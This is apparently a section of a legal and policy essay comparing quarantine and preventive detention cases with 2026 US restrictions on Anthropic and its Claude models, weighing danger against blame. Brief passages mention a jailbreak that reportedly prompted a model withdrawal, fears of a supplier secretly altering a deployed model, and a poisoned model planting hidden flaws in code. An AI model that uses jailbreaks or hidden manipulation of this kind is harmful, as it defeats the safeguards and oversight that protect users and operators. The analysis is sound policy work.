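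*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 other people. All three groups rated intentional harm as more severe than equivalent accidental harm, so legal expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. The judges and lawyers rated accidental harm as less severe than the other participants did, but all three groups rated intentional harm about the same. Baez and colleagues conclude that the experts were less biased. But the gap between the experts' ratings of intentional and accidental harm was wider, so if that gap is the measure of bias, they were more biased.

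Expertise did help with gruesome descriptions, which made the other participants judge an act as morally worse but had no such effect on the judges and lawyers. Findings about criminal lawyers may not apply to risk assessors such as engineers, who don't spend their careers thinking about intent.

Scientists who assess risks also disagree in ways that evidence alone doesn't explain. Slovic and two colleagues surveyed toxicologists for *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992) and found that those who worked in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those who worked for universities or the government. This difference could reflect loyalty, different experience or the kind of person who takes each job. It may have nothing to do with blame, but it shows that training doesn't give scientists a single neutral view of a danger.

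O'Connor and colleagues suspect that doctors, too, can confuse what is safe with what people ought to do. In July 2020 the Texas Medical Association published a chart that ranked going to the beach as riskier for COVID-19 than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although scientists had already found that outdoor spaces were generally safer. Seeing a doctor is a better reason to go out than sunbathing, but the reason for a trip doesn't change the risk of infection. The chart is only anecdotal evidence, since nobody tested how the doctors arrived at their rankings.

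Structured methods, which tell an assessor what to score and how, can probably reduce such effects without removing them. The closest evidence is an experiment on loyalty by the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders with two standard risk tools. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The difference was larger on the tool that left more to the assessor's judgement.

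Some forensic laboratories withhold details about a suspect from the analyst until the analyst has recorded a first opinion. An AI regulator could take a similar precaution by having assessors estimate a model's danger from its test results before they learn who made it. The assessors would then read about the developer's conduct, record a second estimate and explain any change. They could still raise their estimate if the developer had lied about a safety test, but someone else could check whether the increase was reasonable.

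This would work best for models with plenty of test data, and less well for rare catastrophes, where the first estimate is mostly a matter of judgement. It also wouldn't help with the choice of which dangers to look for, which is what interested Douglas. If an agency tests only the models of companies it distrusts, it will find most of the dangers there, even if it scores each one fairly.

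## The record with people: quarantine and preventive detention

Officials can still consider fault when they apply a rule that, as written, ignores it. Governments have confined people as dangers to the public for centuries, so there are many cases to check. Most of the famous cases became famous because someone thought them unfair, so they can show how blame enters a decision about danger, but not how often it does.

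### Mary Mallon and the carriers who stayed free

Mary Mallon, the "Typhoid Mary" of Caruso's example, was an Irish-born cook in New York who spread typhoid without being ill. Soper (1919) describes in *Typhoid Mary* how he found her after a landlord hired him to explain an outbreak at a summer house. She had worked for eight families in ten years, and typhoid had broken out in seven of them. Soper counted 26 cases and one death.

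Mallon refused to give samples. In March 1907 the city's health department took her by force, found the bacteria in her stools and later confined her on North Brother Island in the East River. Soper told her that nobody accused her of meaning harm. *The Budapest Congress*, a column of medical news, reports that when she sued for her release in 1909, Justice Erlanger expressed sympathy but said that the court must protect the community.

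Both men described a restriction based on danger alone, but many other people posed the same kind of danger. *The tragedy of Typhoid Mary* (Prabhu, 2021) quotes a scientist who estimated in 1909 that New York State had about 560 healthy carriers and asked why the authorities had imprisoned only one.

In *Typhoid Mary Under the Microscope*, Barber-Perry (2004) put a similar question to Judith Leavitt, a historian who wrote a book about Mallon. Leavitt answered that Mallon was probably the first healthy carrier identified in the English-speaking world, and officials didn't know what to do with her. Mallon also defied them, and she did endanger the people she cooked for. But Leavitt thinks it counted against her, too, that she was a single Irish immigrant who often lived with a man she hadn't married, and that Soper described her as ugly and masculine, though none of this affected how many people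 she might infect.

In 1910 New York City's health department released Mary Mallon after she promised not to work as a cook. Five years later, 25 people caught typhoid at a Manhattan maternity hospital where she was cooking as Mrs Brown. The department sent her back to North Brother Island, where she stayed until she died in 1938.

Soper openly explains this second confinement in terms of blame. He writes that Mallon had once had rights as the innocent victim of an infection, but was now "a woman who could not claim innocence" and had lost them. If danger had been the only ground for confining her, her innocence would not have mattered in either 1907 or 1915.

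But her broken promise was also good evidence that another promise probably wouldn't keep her out of kitchens, and that the department could lose track of her for years. *Typhoid Control in an Era of Antimicrobial Resistance* notes that most other carriers could stay in their communities if they agreed to precautions such as avoiding food work.

But many carriers disobeyed and stayed free, Leavitt writes in an extract published as PBS's *Typhoid Mary*. Even when carriers worked in restaurants or dairies, officials were reluctant to do more than persuade them to quit and occasionally check on them, according to Origins' *Who Was Typhoid Mary?*. The number of victims doesn't explain Mallon's notoriety either. In *Typhoid Mary's infamy recalled with each new epidemic*, O'Toole points out that Tony Labella, another New York carrier, infected more than twice as many people but is not remembered.

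Prejudice against Irish women can't be the whole explanation. Time magazine reported that New York had also sent a carpenter, Frederick Moersch, to an island in the East River, although Prabhu says that only Mallon was imprisoned. Moersch had broken a promise not to work around other people's food, and the city had traced 58 typhoid cases to his daughter's ice cream parlour. The magazine wrote that he might stay on the island for life. In Chicago, Jennie Barmore refused to stop cooking for the lodgers in her boarding house, which was her family's only source of income. Officials confined her to her own home and put a warning sign at the front.

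Danger and defiance are therefore enough to explain why New York restricted Mallon again in 1915, but not why it treated her so much more harshly than other people who broke the rules. Leavitt thinks officials made an "object lesson" of her. If so, they confined her partly to influence other carriers, which Shaw calls manipulative harm.

Cooking had paid Mallon well, the laundry job she got after her release paid less, and nobody had convinced her that she was dangerous. These facts make her less blameworthy but no less infectious. They would still have mattered to officials who wanted only to prevent typhoid, because they suggested a milder measure. If she went back to cooking for the money, a decent wage for other work might have kept her out of kitchens while restricting her liberty far less than quarantine did. The authorities did find jobs or pay the rent for some other carriers.

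England may have had a worse case. The Independent's *Typhoid carriers 'detained for life in asylum'* (2008) relays a BBC report that at least 43 women who carried typhoid were detained for life at the Long Grove asylum in Surrey. The sex ratio alone doesn't show prejudice, since Time's *Typhoid Carrier* reported four female carriers for every male one. It is more revealing that the asylum reportedly went on holding the women after antibiotics arrived in the 1950s, now on grounds of mental health. A restriction based on infection should have ended when doctors could cure the infection. The Department of Health denied that there had ever been a policy of locking carriers up, and most of the hospital's records no longer exist.

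### A quarantine line that followed race

In May 1900 San Francisco's board of health reported nine deaths from bubonic plague and put twelve blocks around Chinatown under quarantine, with about 10,000 people inside. Jew Ho, who ran a grocery there, sued because his customers from elsewhere in the city could no longer reach him. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al*, Morrow (1900) ordered the city to lift the general quarantine.

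One objection to San Francisco's plague quarantine was that it increased the danger. Health officers normally isolate the infected house, so that as few people as possible are exposed. San Francisco had shut the sick in with the healthy and let them mix freely, and the quarantined area included two or three blocks where nobody had reported a case. If the plague was in the area, this would help it spread.

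The other was discrimination. On Stockton Street the quarantine line ran behind two properties belonging to people of another race, leaving them outside while their Chinese neighbours were inside. The board explained that Chinese residents might infect one another. Morrow rejected this and compared the case to an earlier one in which officials had enforced a laundry rule "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

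Stockton Street was almost a controlled experiment, because neighbours of different races faced much the same exposure. It reveals prejudice, which isn't quite the same as blame. The board admitted that it didn't know whether Jew Ho had ever had the plague, and it didn't claim that he had done anything wrong. The useful question is therefore whether officials would have treated an equally exposed white grocer the same way, not whether a good excuse would have changed their decision.

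The same question applies to a federal order from that year, which told transport companies to refuse "Asiatics" who had no health certificate. The order, as it appears in *Wong Wai v. Williamson* (Morrow, 1900), mentions race where one would expect it to mention exposure.

Morrow doubted that there was any plague in San Francisco, but he left that question to the board and said that even a suspicion of plague would justify action. He allowed the board to isolate any house it had reason to think was infected. The board was right about the plague, which killed more than a hundred people in the city by 1904, but it had restricted the wrong people.

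### Seven questions about punishment

Courts need to distinguish protection from punishment because people facing punishment have extra rights. In the United States, these include the safeguards of a criminal trial and protection against being punished twice for the same crime or under a law passed after the act.

The usual American test for whether a measure is a punishment comes from *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), in which the Supreme Court struck down laws that stripped citizenship from people who left the country, or stayed abroad, to avoid the draft. The Court listed seven questions that help to decide the matter, but it didn't have to work through them in that case because the laws' history made it clear that Congress had meant to punish.

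These questions became important in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1997. Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children for decades. When he had served about ten years for his latest offences, Kansas used a new law to confine him indefinitely as a "sexually violent predator". He argued that this was a second punishment, and that the law had not existed when he committed his crimes. The Court rejected his argument by five votes to four. It answered most of the questions in its opinion, though it didn't go through the list in order.

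| Question from *Mendoza-Martinez* | The majority's view in *Hendricks* |
|---|---|
| Does the measure restrain the person? | Yes, but detention isn't always punishment |
| Have people historically regarded it as punishment? | No, states have long confined dangerous people with mental disorders |
| Does it depend on "scienter", meaning guilty knowledge or intent? | No |
| Does it serve retribution or deterrence? | No, and people who can't control themselves are hard to deter |
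| Is the conduct already a crime? | Past crimes matter only as evidence |
| Does it have another purpose? | Yes, protecting the public |
| Is it excessive for that purpose? | No, because it ends when the danger ends |

Because the Kansas legislature had called the confinement civil, the majority required Hendricks to provide "the clearest proof" that it was punitive. That makes the test easier for a government to pass, including one that has worded its statute carefully.

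Kansas could not have confined Hendricks just because he was dangerous. In a later case, *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a state must prove an additional factor, such as a mental illness. People usually blame someone less if he can't control himself, but Kansas had already imprisoned Hendricks as a responsible adult before it confined him for having too little control over himself. The two positions are just about compatible, since a man can find it very hard to control an urge without being legally insane, but together they allowed the state to hold him on both grounds in turn.

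### When past wrongdoing is the evidence

The Kansas law applied only to people convicted of or charged with a sexually violent offence. Hendricks's confinement therefore depended on earlier findings of guilt, although guilt was not the legal ground for it. His convictions made him eligible for confinement and then helped persuade a jury that he was likely to offend again.

The majority replied that Kansas used past crimes "solely for evidentiary purposes". Using them this way need not mean condemning the person who committed them, just as a regulator can treat a developer's lie about a safety test as evidence without blaming the developer.

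The Kansas law also covered people whom a court had found not guilty because of insanity, which strongly supports this reply. Insanity is about as good an excuse as criminal law recognises, and it made no difference to whether Kansas could confine someone.

It is harder to explain why the law required an offence at all. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of raping someone within five years. One has a conviction, and the other has told his doctor about urges that he has never acted on. A state concerned only with danger would have the same reason to confine both, but the Kansas law allowed it to confine only the man with the conviction. The requirement could reflect distrust of predictions rather than blame. A legislature could sensibly demand at least one proven or formally alleged act before anyone can be confined, for the reasons Caruso gives against detaining people who have committed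 no crime. But the past offence would then be more than evidence of danger, because it would also help decide who keeps the protection that other dangerous people have.

The timing also counts against Kansas. Justice Breyer, in dissent, pointed out that the state waited to commit Hendricks for treatment until he was about to leave prison, and then provided hardly any treatment. If his disorder was the reason for confining him, it was just as good a reason ten years earlier. The majority replied that he was the first person committed under the law and that treatment had since improved.

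Preventive detention has also involved judgements of character. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes the Kansas legislature's finding that such offenders generally have "antisocial personality features" that existing treatments don't help. Psychiatrists use "antisocial" as a technical term, but they diagnose antisocial personality disorder partly from lawbreaking, deceit and lack of remorse. The label may still predict future crimes, but a jury that hears it also hears a criticism of the man, and may not separate that criticism from the prediction.

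Even people who keep facts, value judgements and blame apart can overestimate what a criminal record proves. Suppose 1,000 men have the record required for preventive detention, and 200 of them will offend again. If an assessment flags 75% of those 200 and 25% of the other 800, the state would confine 150 men who would have offended again and 200 who would not. Those 200 could not prove the assessment wrong by living harmlessly outside, because they would be locked up.

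Tests can show when a carrier has stopped producing bacteria, but a detainee's past crimes are the same at his tenth annual review as at his first. If assessors rely mainly on those crimes, their estimate of the danger he poses will hardly change. The confinement is supposed to last only as long as the danger does, but reviews of this kind would seldom find that it had ended.

### A German prison with better rooms

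In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights paid much less attention to the label. In 1986, a German court had convicted M. of attempted murder and robbery and sentenced him to five years in prison, followed by "preventive detention". At the time, such detention could last no more than ten years for someone detained for the first time. In 1998 the German parliament abolished that limit, including for people already in detention. M. would have gone free in 2001 under the old limit, but the authorities kept him in detention.

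Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled that this detention was not a punishment, because it served to protect the public and didn't depend on guilt. The European Court noted that M. was held in a separate wing of an ordinary prison, with small privileges such as wearing his own clothes, and received little psychological help beyond what other prisoners got. Only people convicted of serious crimes could be detained this way, criminal courts made the decisions, and the detention had no end date. The judges concluded that the detention was a penalty, and that Germany had broken the European Convention on Human Rights by increasing it after the crime.

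They could reach this conclusion without denying that M. was dangerous. Germany had good evidence that he was, but it chose a response that prisoners could hardly tell apart from punishment.

Germany then built separate centres with much more therapy. In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the European Court accepted that detaining a murderer in one of them to treat his mental disorder was no longer a penalty. His crime was as much a part of the evidence as M.'s had been, but the state had changed how it treated the people it detained. This suggests that using past crimes as evidence doesn't by itself turn protection into punishment, and that conditions inside are a better guide than the wording of the law.

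### Confinement as a last resort

The European Court applied a form of the least infringement principle to disease in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005). Enhorn had infected a younger man with HIV before learning that he had it himself. A medical officer told him to use condoms, tell his partners about his infection and keep his medical appointments. When he missed some appointments, a Swedish court ordered him to be isolated in hospital. Courts kept extending the order for almost seven years, though he ran away several times and was confined for only about a year and a half.

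The European Court asked whether the disease was dangerous to the public and whether confinement was the last resort, meaning that the authorities had considered milder measures and found them insufficient. HIV clearly met the first condition. Sweden lost on the second because its government couldn't name any milder measures it had considered and rejected. There was also no sign that Enhorn had infected anyone during his long periods at large.

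Enhorn's missed appointments were weak evidence that he might ignore other instructions, since someone can avoid doctors and still use condoms. A court that treats disobedience as a fault will tend to respond to all of it alike. Considering milder measures forces officials to say which instruction the person is likely to break and what would happen if he did. Mallon's first confinement would probably have failed this test, because the alternative doctors offered was to remove her gall bladder, which PBS describes as a very dangerous operation at the time. Her second would have been more likely to pass, since by then the city had tried releasing her on a promise.

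### Companies and software

Much of this law exists because confinement takes away a person's bodily freedom. Withdrawing a company's product confines no one, so a regulator can do it without proving a mental disorder or anything equivalent.

Companies do have some protection against punishment under another name. In *Hudson v. United States*, also decided in 1997, the Supreme Court applied the *Mendoza-Martinez* questions to fines and a banking ban that a regulator had imposed on three bankers, and held that these were civil measures. In *G.I.E.M. v. Italy* (2018), the European Court found that Italy had punished several companies by confiscating their land over illegal building, although the companies had not been parties to the criminal trial. The distinction between protection and punishment therefore still applies when only money and permission to do business are at stake.

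Kansas could learn how Hendricks would behave outside only by releasing him, whereas a laboratory can test a withdrawn AI model thousands of times on isolated computers, change it and test it again. A regulator with this option has less reason to rely on what the developer did years ago. As with any model, these tests may still miss behaviour that appears only in real use.

A developer's record is also evidence about the developer, who can be separated from the model. Suppose a company that faked its safety tests sells its model to a careful rival. The model still needs new tests, because the old results are worthless. But the seller's dishonesty is no longer a reason to expect that the next flaw will go unrepaired, because the rival will be doing the repairs. If the regulator keeps the same restriction after new tests have shown that the model is safe, it is probably still punishing the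 seller. People can't be separated from their histories in this way, so Mallon took both her infection and her reputation to every kitchen where she worked.

The comparison on Stockton Street applies to AI with little change. If two companies offer the same model with the same safeguards to the same customers, and a regulator restricts only one, it should be able to name a difference that affects the danger. Nationality is a difficult case. San Francisco's board of health could not show that the grocer Jew Ho had been near the plague, and his race was not evidence of it. A company's home country, however, may determine which government can order it to hand over data or alter a model. That can be a real difference in risk, but the regulator would need to show that it affects this particular model.

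## The record with AI: United States restrictions in 2026

The United States government restricted the AI developer Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, designated the company a "supply chain risk". In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for nineteen days. Two federal courts have examined the March designation and reached opposite results, but the government hasn't disclosed its reasons for the June restriction.

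### How a contract dispute became a security risk

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The contract terms always forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. While these limits were in force, the Department granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and later awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

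In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. Officials answered that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Tests can measure how often Claude would pick the wrong target, but they can't settle whether a company or a government should decide what error rate is acceptable.

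On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", told his department to designate it a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

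Both men were blaming the company, since they condemned its character and its motives. But an angry official can still be right about a danger, so the reasons behind the designation itself matter more. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave them in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk had grown in four steps:

1. Anthropic insisted on limits that went beyond the law;
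2. it asked for an approval role in military operations;
3. it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press";
4. its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

Michael feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.

The second step would be a real danger, because soldiers could die while waiting for a company's permission. Michael later explained that he was referring to a December meeting at which Anthropic said the Department would have to call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence of any wider demand. The third step, criticising the government in a newspaper, doesn't make software more likely to fail, so it matters only as evidence of what the company might do next.

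Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

### A statute about adversaries

On 27 August Lin ruled against the designation under the first statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. That section defines a supply chain risk as the danger of "an adversary" sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subverting it. Lin read it as a law against covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had argued openly over a contract, and she wrote that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or refusing to change its terms.

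The government had also dropped much of its technical case by then. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger from new versions. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the military is running it, or that the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" (a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect), and its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the supplier.

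Distrust can be a legitimate part of a risk estimate, but open refusal is weak evidence of secret sabotage. A company that planned to tamper with its model would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. The government's best reply is that a company with strong moral objections might be tempted to build them into the next version even after signing the contract. It had little evidence for this beyond the press coverage and one executive's question about an operation. Anthropic took no action after that question, and Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

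Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a measure, the government must prove that it would have taken the same measure anyway. This test resembles an experiment that holds the danger constant and varies only whether people disapprove of the company. The government said it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the term in silence.

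Lin did not believe this, for several reasons. The same limits had been in force for two years without anyone recording a supply chain risk, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth had ordered in January that all the Department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. A limit that was acceptable in 2025 could therefore have become a problem in 2026 even if the Department's attitude to Anthropic had not changed.

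A third, stronger reason comes from the government's lawyers, who had said that Anthropic might secretly alter future models regardless of what its contract allowed. If so, signing wouldn't have removed the danger, and refusing to sign could at most have revealed it.

The order of events also made Lin suspicious. Hegseth announced the conclusion one business day before Michael produced the supporting memo. The Department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. Unlike an assessor in a blind review, he knew whose model he was judging. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

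Lin thought that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also contradicted the designation, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it. This argument is less convincing, because the more an army depends on a supplier, the more harm the supplier can do by failing it. Michael's email is harder to reconcile with the designation, because it is strange to seek a new contract with a company considered likely to commit sabotage.

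Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report. She left the Department free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

### A statute about anyone

The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges to it go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny.

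FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that this provision, too, was about enemies. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Katsas instead read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

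On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version, and the risk is that the training will deny the Department a use it wants. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Good intentions are about the best excuse a supplier can offer, and since they made no difference here, his reading contains no hidden blame in that respect.

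He also answered the point that Anthropic can't reach a deployed model. The Department will need newer versions, he wrote, because it can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Lin had considered the same danger and replied that the Department tests each new model and decides when to install it. Testing helps but can miss rare or hidden behaviour, so Katsas's worry has some basis, though it applies to every AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable". Both descriptions also apply to Claude's competitors.

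Katsas thought the difference was that Anthropic had refused a term the Department considered essential. He rejected the free speech claim for the same reason. He agreed that the Constitution protects the company's campaigning on AI safety, but found that the campaigning hadn't caused the exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that can enforce a limit the Department finds unreasonable poses a certainty of manipulation rather than a risk of it. The company that replaces Anthropic would then have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

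| | Lin, California | Katsas, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is about hostile, covert acts | No |
| Main reason for the restriction | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Milder measures | The Department gave no sign of considering any | The Secretary could choose a clean break |
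| Telling Anthropic only afterwards | Unlawful, since nothing was urgent | Lawful, since the Department needed to move quickly |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

### What changes when motive is left out

Katsas and Lin disagree less about the meaning of risk than the outcomes suggest. Katsas said that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. That section is about adversaries, while the law Katsas applied is about any person, and this difference in wording explains much of the difference in outcome. It doesn't explain all of it, because Henderson read the broader law in nearly the same way as Lin read section 3252.

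When the definition leaves out motive, officials don't have to judge whether a supplier is to blame, but the supplier also loses a defence. Under section 3252, a supplier can win by showing that there is no reason to think it hostile. Under FASCSA, as Katsas reads it, good faith is irrelevant, so officials can restrict companies that they couldn't restrict under section 3252. Anthropic complains in its request for a rehearing that this gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As Shaw argued about quarantine, leaving out blame doesn't lower the standard of justification.

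The rest of the definition isn't purely factual either. Suppose a manufacturer sells the army trucks that can't go faster than 100 kilometres an hour, because it thinks the tyres might burst above that speed. The limiter denies the army a function it wants but may also prevent crashes, so somebody has to decide whether to call it a defect or a safety feature. Similarly, a commander who needs autonomous weapons will see a limit on them as a danger, while anyone who doubts that Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer will see it as a protection. Katsas left that judgement to the Secretary. This is a reasonable view of who should run an army, but it makes the finding of risk depend on what the Secretary wants to do.

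Officials can still act out of blame when the definition they apply is neutral. The same people used much the same memo to support both designations, a few days after the President and the Secretary had publicly condemned the company. Lin and Katsas disagree about how much the anger mattered. The evidence supports Lin more strongly on the sweeping measures, such as the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Katsas is more persuasive on the narrower decision to remove Claude from military systems, because even an official who admired Anthropic might not want to rely on a supplier that had refused an essential term.

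The comparison is limited because the courts reviewed different decisions on different records, and Lin's case included the social media posts as measures in their own right. The D.C. Circuit also deferred heavily to the Department on national security, so its ruling shows that the Department could reasonably see a risk, not that the risk was large. When the court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict (quotation from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A judge who weighs the harms of the two possible errors in this way will let the government act on fairly weak evidence.

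The case was also about risk to defence systems, not risk to the public. An army choosing its suppliers is more like a customer than a regulator, and customers are free to be selective. A regulator would need a much better reason to take the same model away from everyone.

The law may still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to do so, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

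### Nineteen days in June

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June also affected ordinary customers. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts. The reported concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said other models had the same weakness.

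That claim would be a good objection if the other models were equally capable. Suppose a jailbreak works in 10% of attempts on each of two models and that, once jailbroken, the stronger model succeeds in 40% of the attacks it tries and the weaker one in 4%. A criminal would then succeed in 4% of attempts with the stronger model and 0.4% with the weaker one. The stronger model would be ten times as dangerous despite having the same weakness, so a regulator could sensibly withdraw it alone. If the models were about equally strong, withdrawing one would mostly send criminals to the other.

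Export controls are also an odd tool for this problem, because they are meant to keep technology from foreign buyers and a jailbreak works just as well for users in the United States. They may have been the quickest power available, and an official who finds a serious danger can't wait for Congress to write a better law.

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. This is evidence against the theory that officials were only pursuing a company they disliked, since they were also cautious about a competitor. It isn't conclusive, because a request is milder than an order, and limiting a new release disrupts fewer people than withdrawing a model they already use. But both differences could reflect when the danger was discovered rather than dislike of Anthropic, since a request may be enough before release, while an order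 may be needed afterwards.

There is some reason to suspect political pressure, since the same administration had denounced Anthropic less than four months earlier and did not disclose its reasoning. But in April, according to Lin, Amodei had productive talks at the White House about working together on the company's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The government also lifted the order after nineteen days, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to hurt Anthropic, unless it had got something it wanted.

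The short duration and the treatment of GPT-5.6 fit a security measure better than a punishment. This judgement is based on the outline of events, and the Commerce Department's reasons could change it. Both motives may also have played a part, if officials responded more strongly to a real jailbreak because they already distrusted the company.

### Four tests for an outsider

People outside government can rarely see an official's motives, but they can check whether a restriction behaves as one based on danger should.

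Published criteria are the first thing to look for. If a restriction is based on danger, a rival should be able to read the rule and work out whether its own model is dangerous enough to be covered. The supply chain designations partly meet this standard, because both statutes are public and the Department filed its whole record in open court after Anthropic sued. The June order doesn't. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis treats the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

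Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a jailbreak would help people use it. But the government could say what kind of harm it feared and how capable a model must be to cause it, and show the details to a judge or an independent tester.

A second test is whether a restriction treats similar systems alike, which San Francisco's quarantine line failed to do on Stockton Street. The result for Anthropic depends on which danger the government meant. If it feared hidden changes to a model, only its distrust of Anthropic could justify singling the company out, because it conceded that Claude is no riskier than other black boxes. If it feared losing access to lawful uses, Anthropic did differ from suppliers that had accepted the term. Henderson worried that the next company to refuse would face the same threat, which would suggest equal treatment but would not make the rule a good one.

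The remedy should also fit the danger. The risk that a model will fail or misbehave in battle is a reason to keep it out of military systems, but not a reason for the Federal Housing Finance Agency to stop using it, as that agency did on 27 February, or for an army boot maker to stop using it for its accounts. Hegseth's order covered any business between a military contractor and Anthropic, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

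In other respects the remedy was too narrow. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors under a general licence could still use Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If a poisoned model might plant hidden flaws, the code it writes would be an obvious place for them. The Department of War could have banned this use separately, but a designation that left it out didn't match the danger very closely. The Department of War also allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. That delay is easier to defend, because suddenly removing software that people rely on can also be dangerous.

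The last test is whether the government lifts the restriction when the danger falls. Hegseth wrote in February that the relationship had been "permanently altered" and that his decision was final. The formal letter gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal, and on 3 June he refused to reconsider. It is unclear what the company could have done to get the restriction lifted. Accepting the contract term would have dealt with the danger Katsas described, but the government had told Lin that it would still fear secret changes. The government could have named a test that Claude would have to pass, or asked for an independent inspection of each new version.

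The June order is better in this respect because it ended after nineteen days. How much better depends on what the Commerce Department required before lifting it. The restriction ended for the right reason if Anthropic had to block the jailbreak and show that the repair worked. If Anthropic had to make an unrelated concession instead, the models were as dangerous on 1 July as on 12 June.
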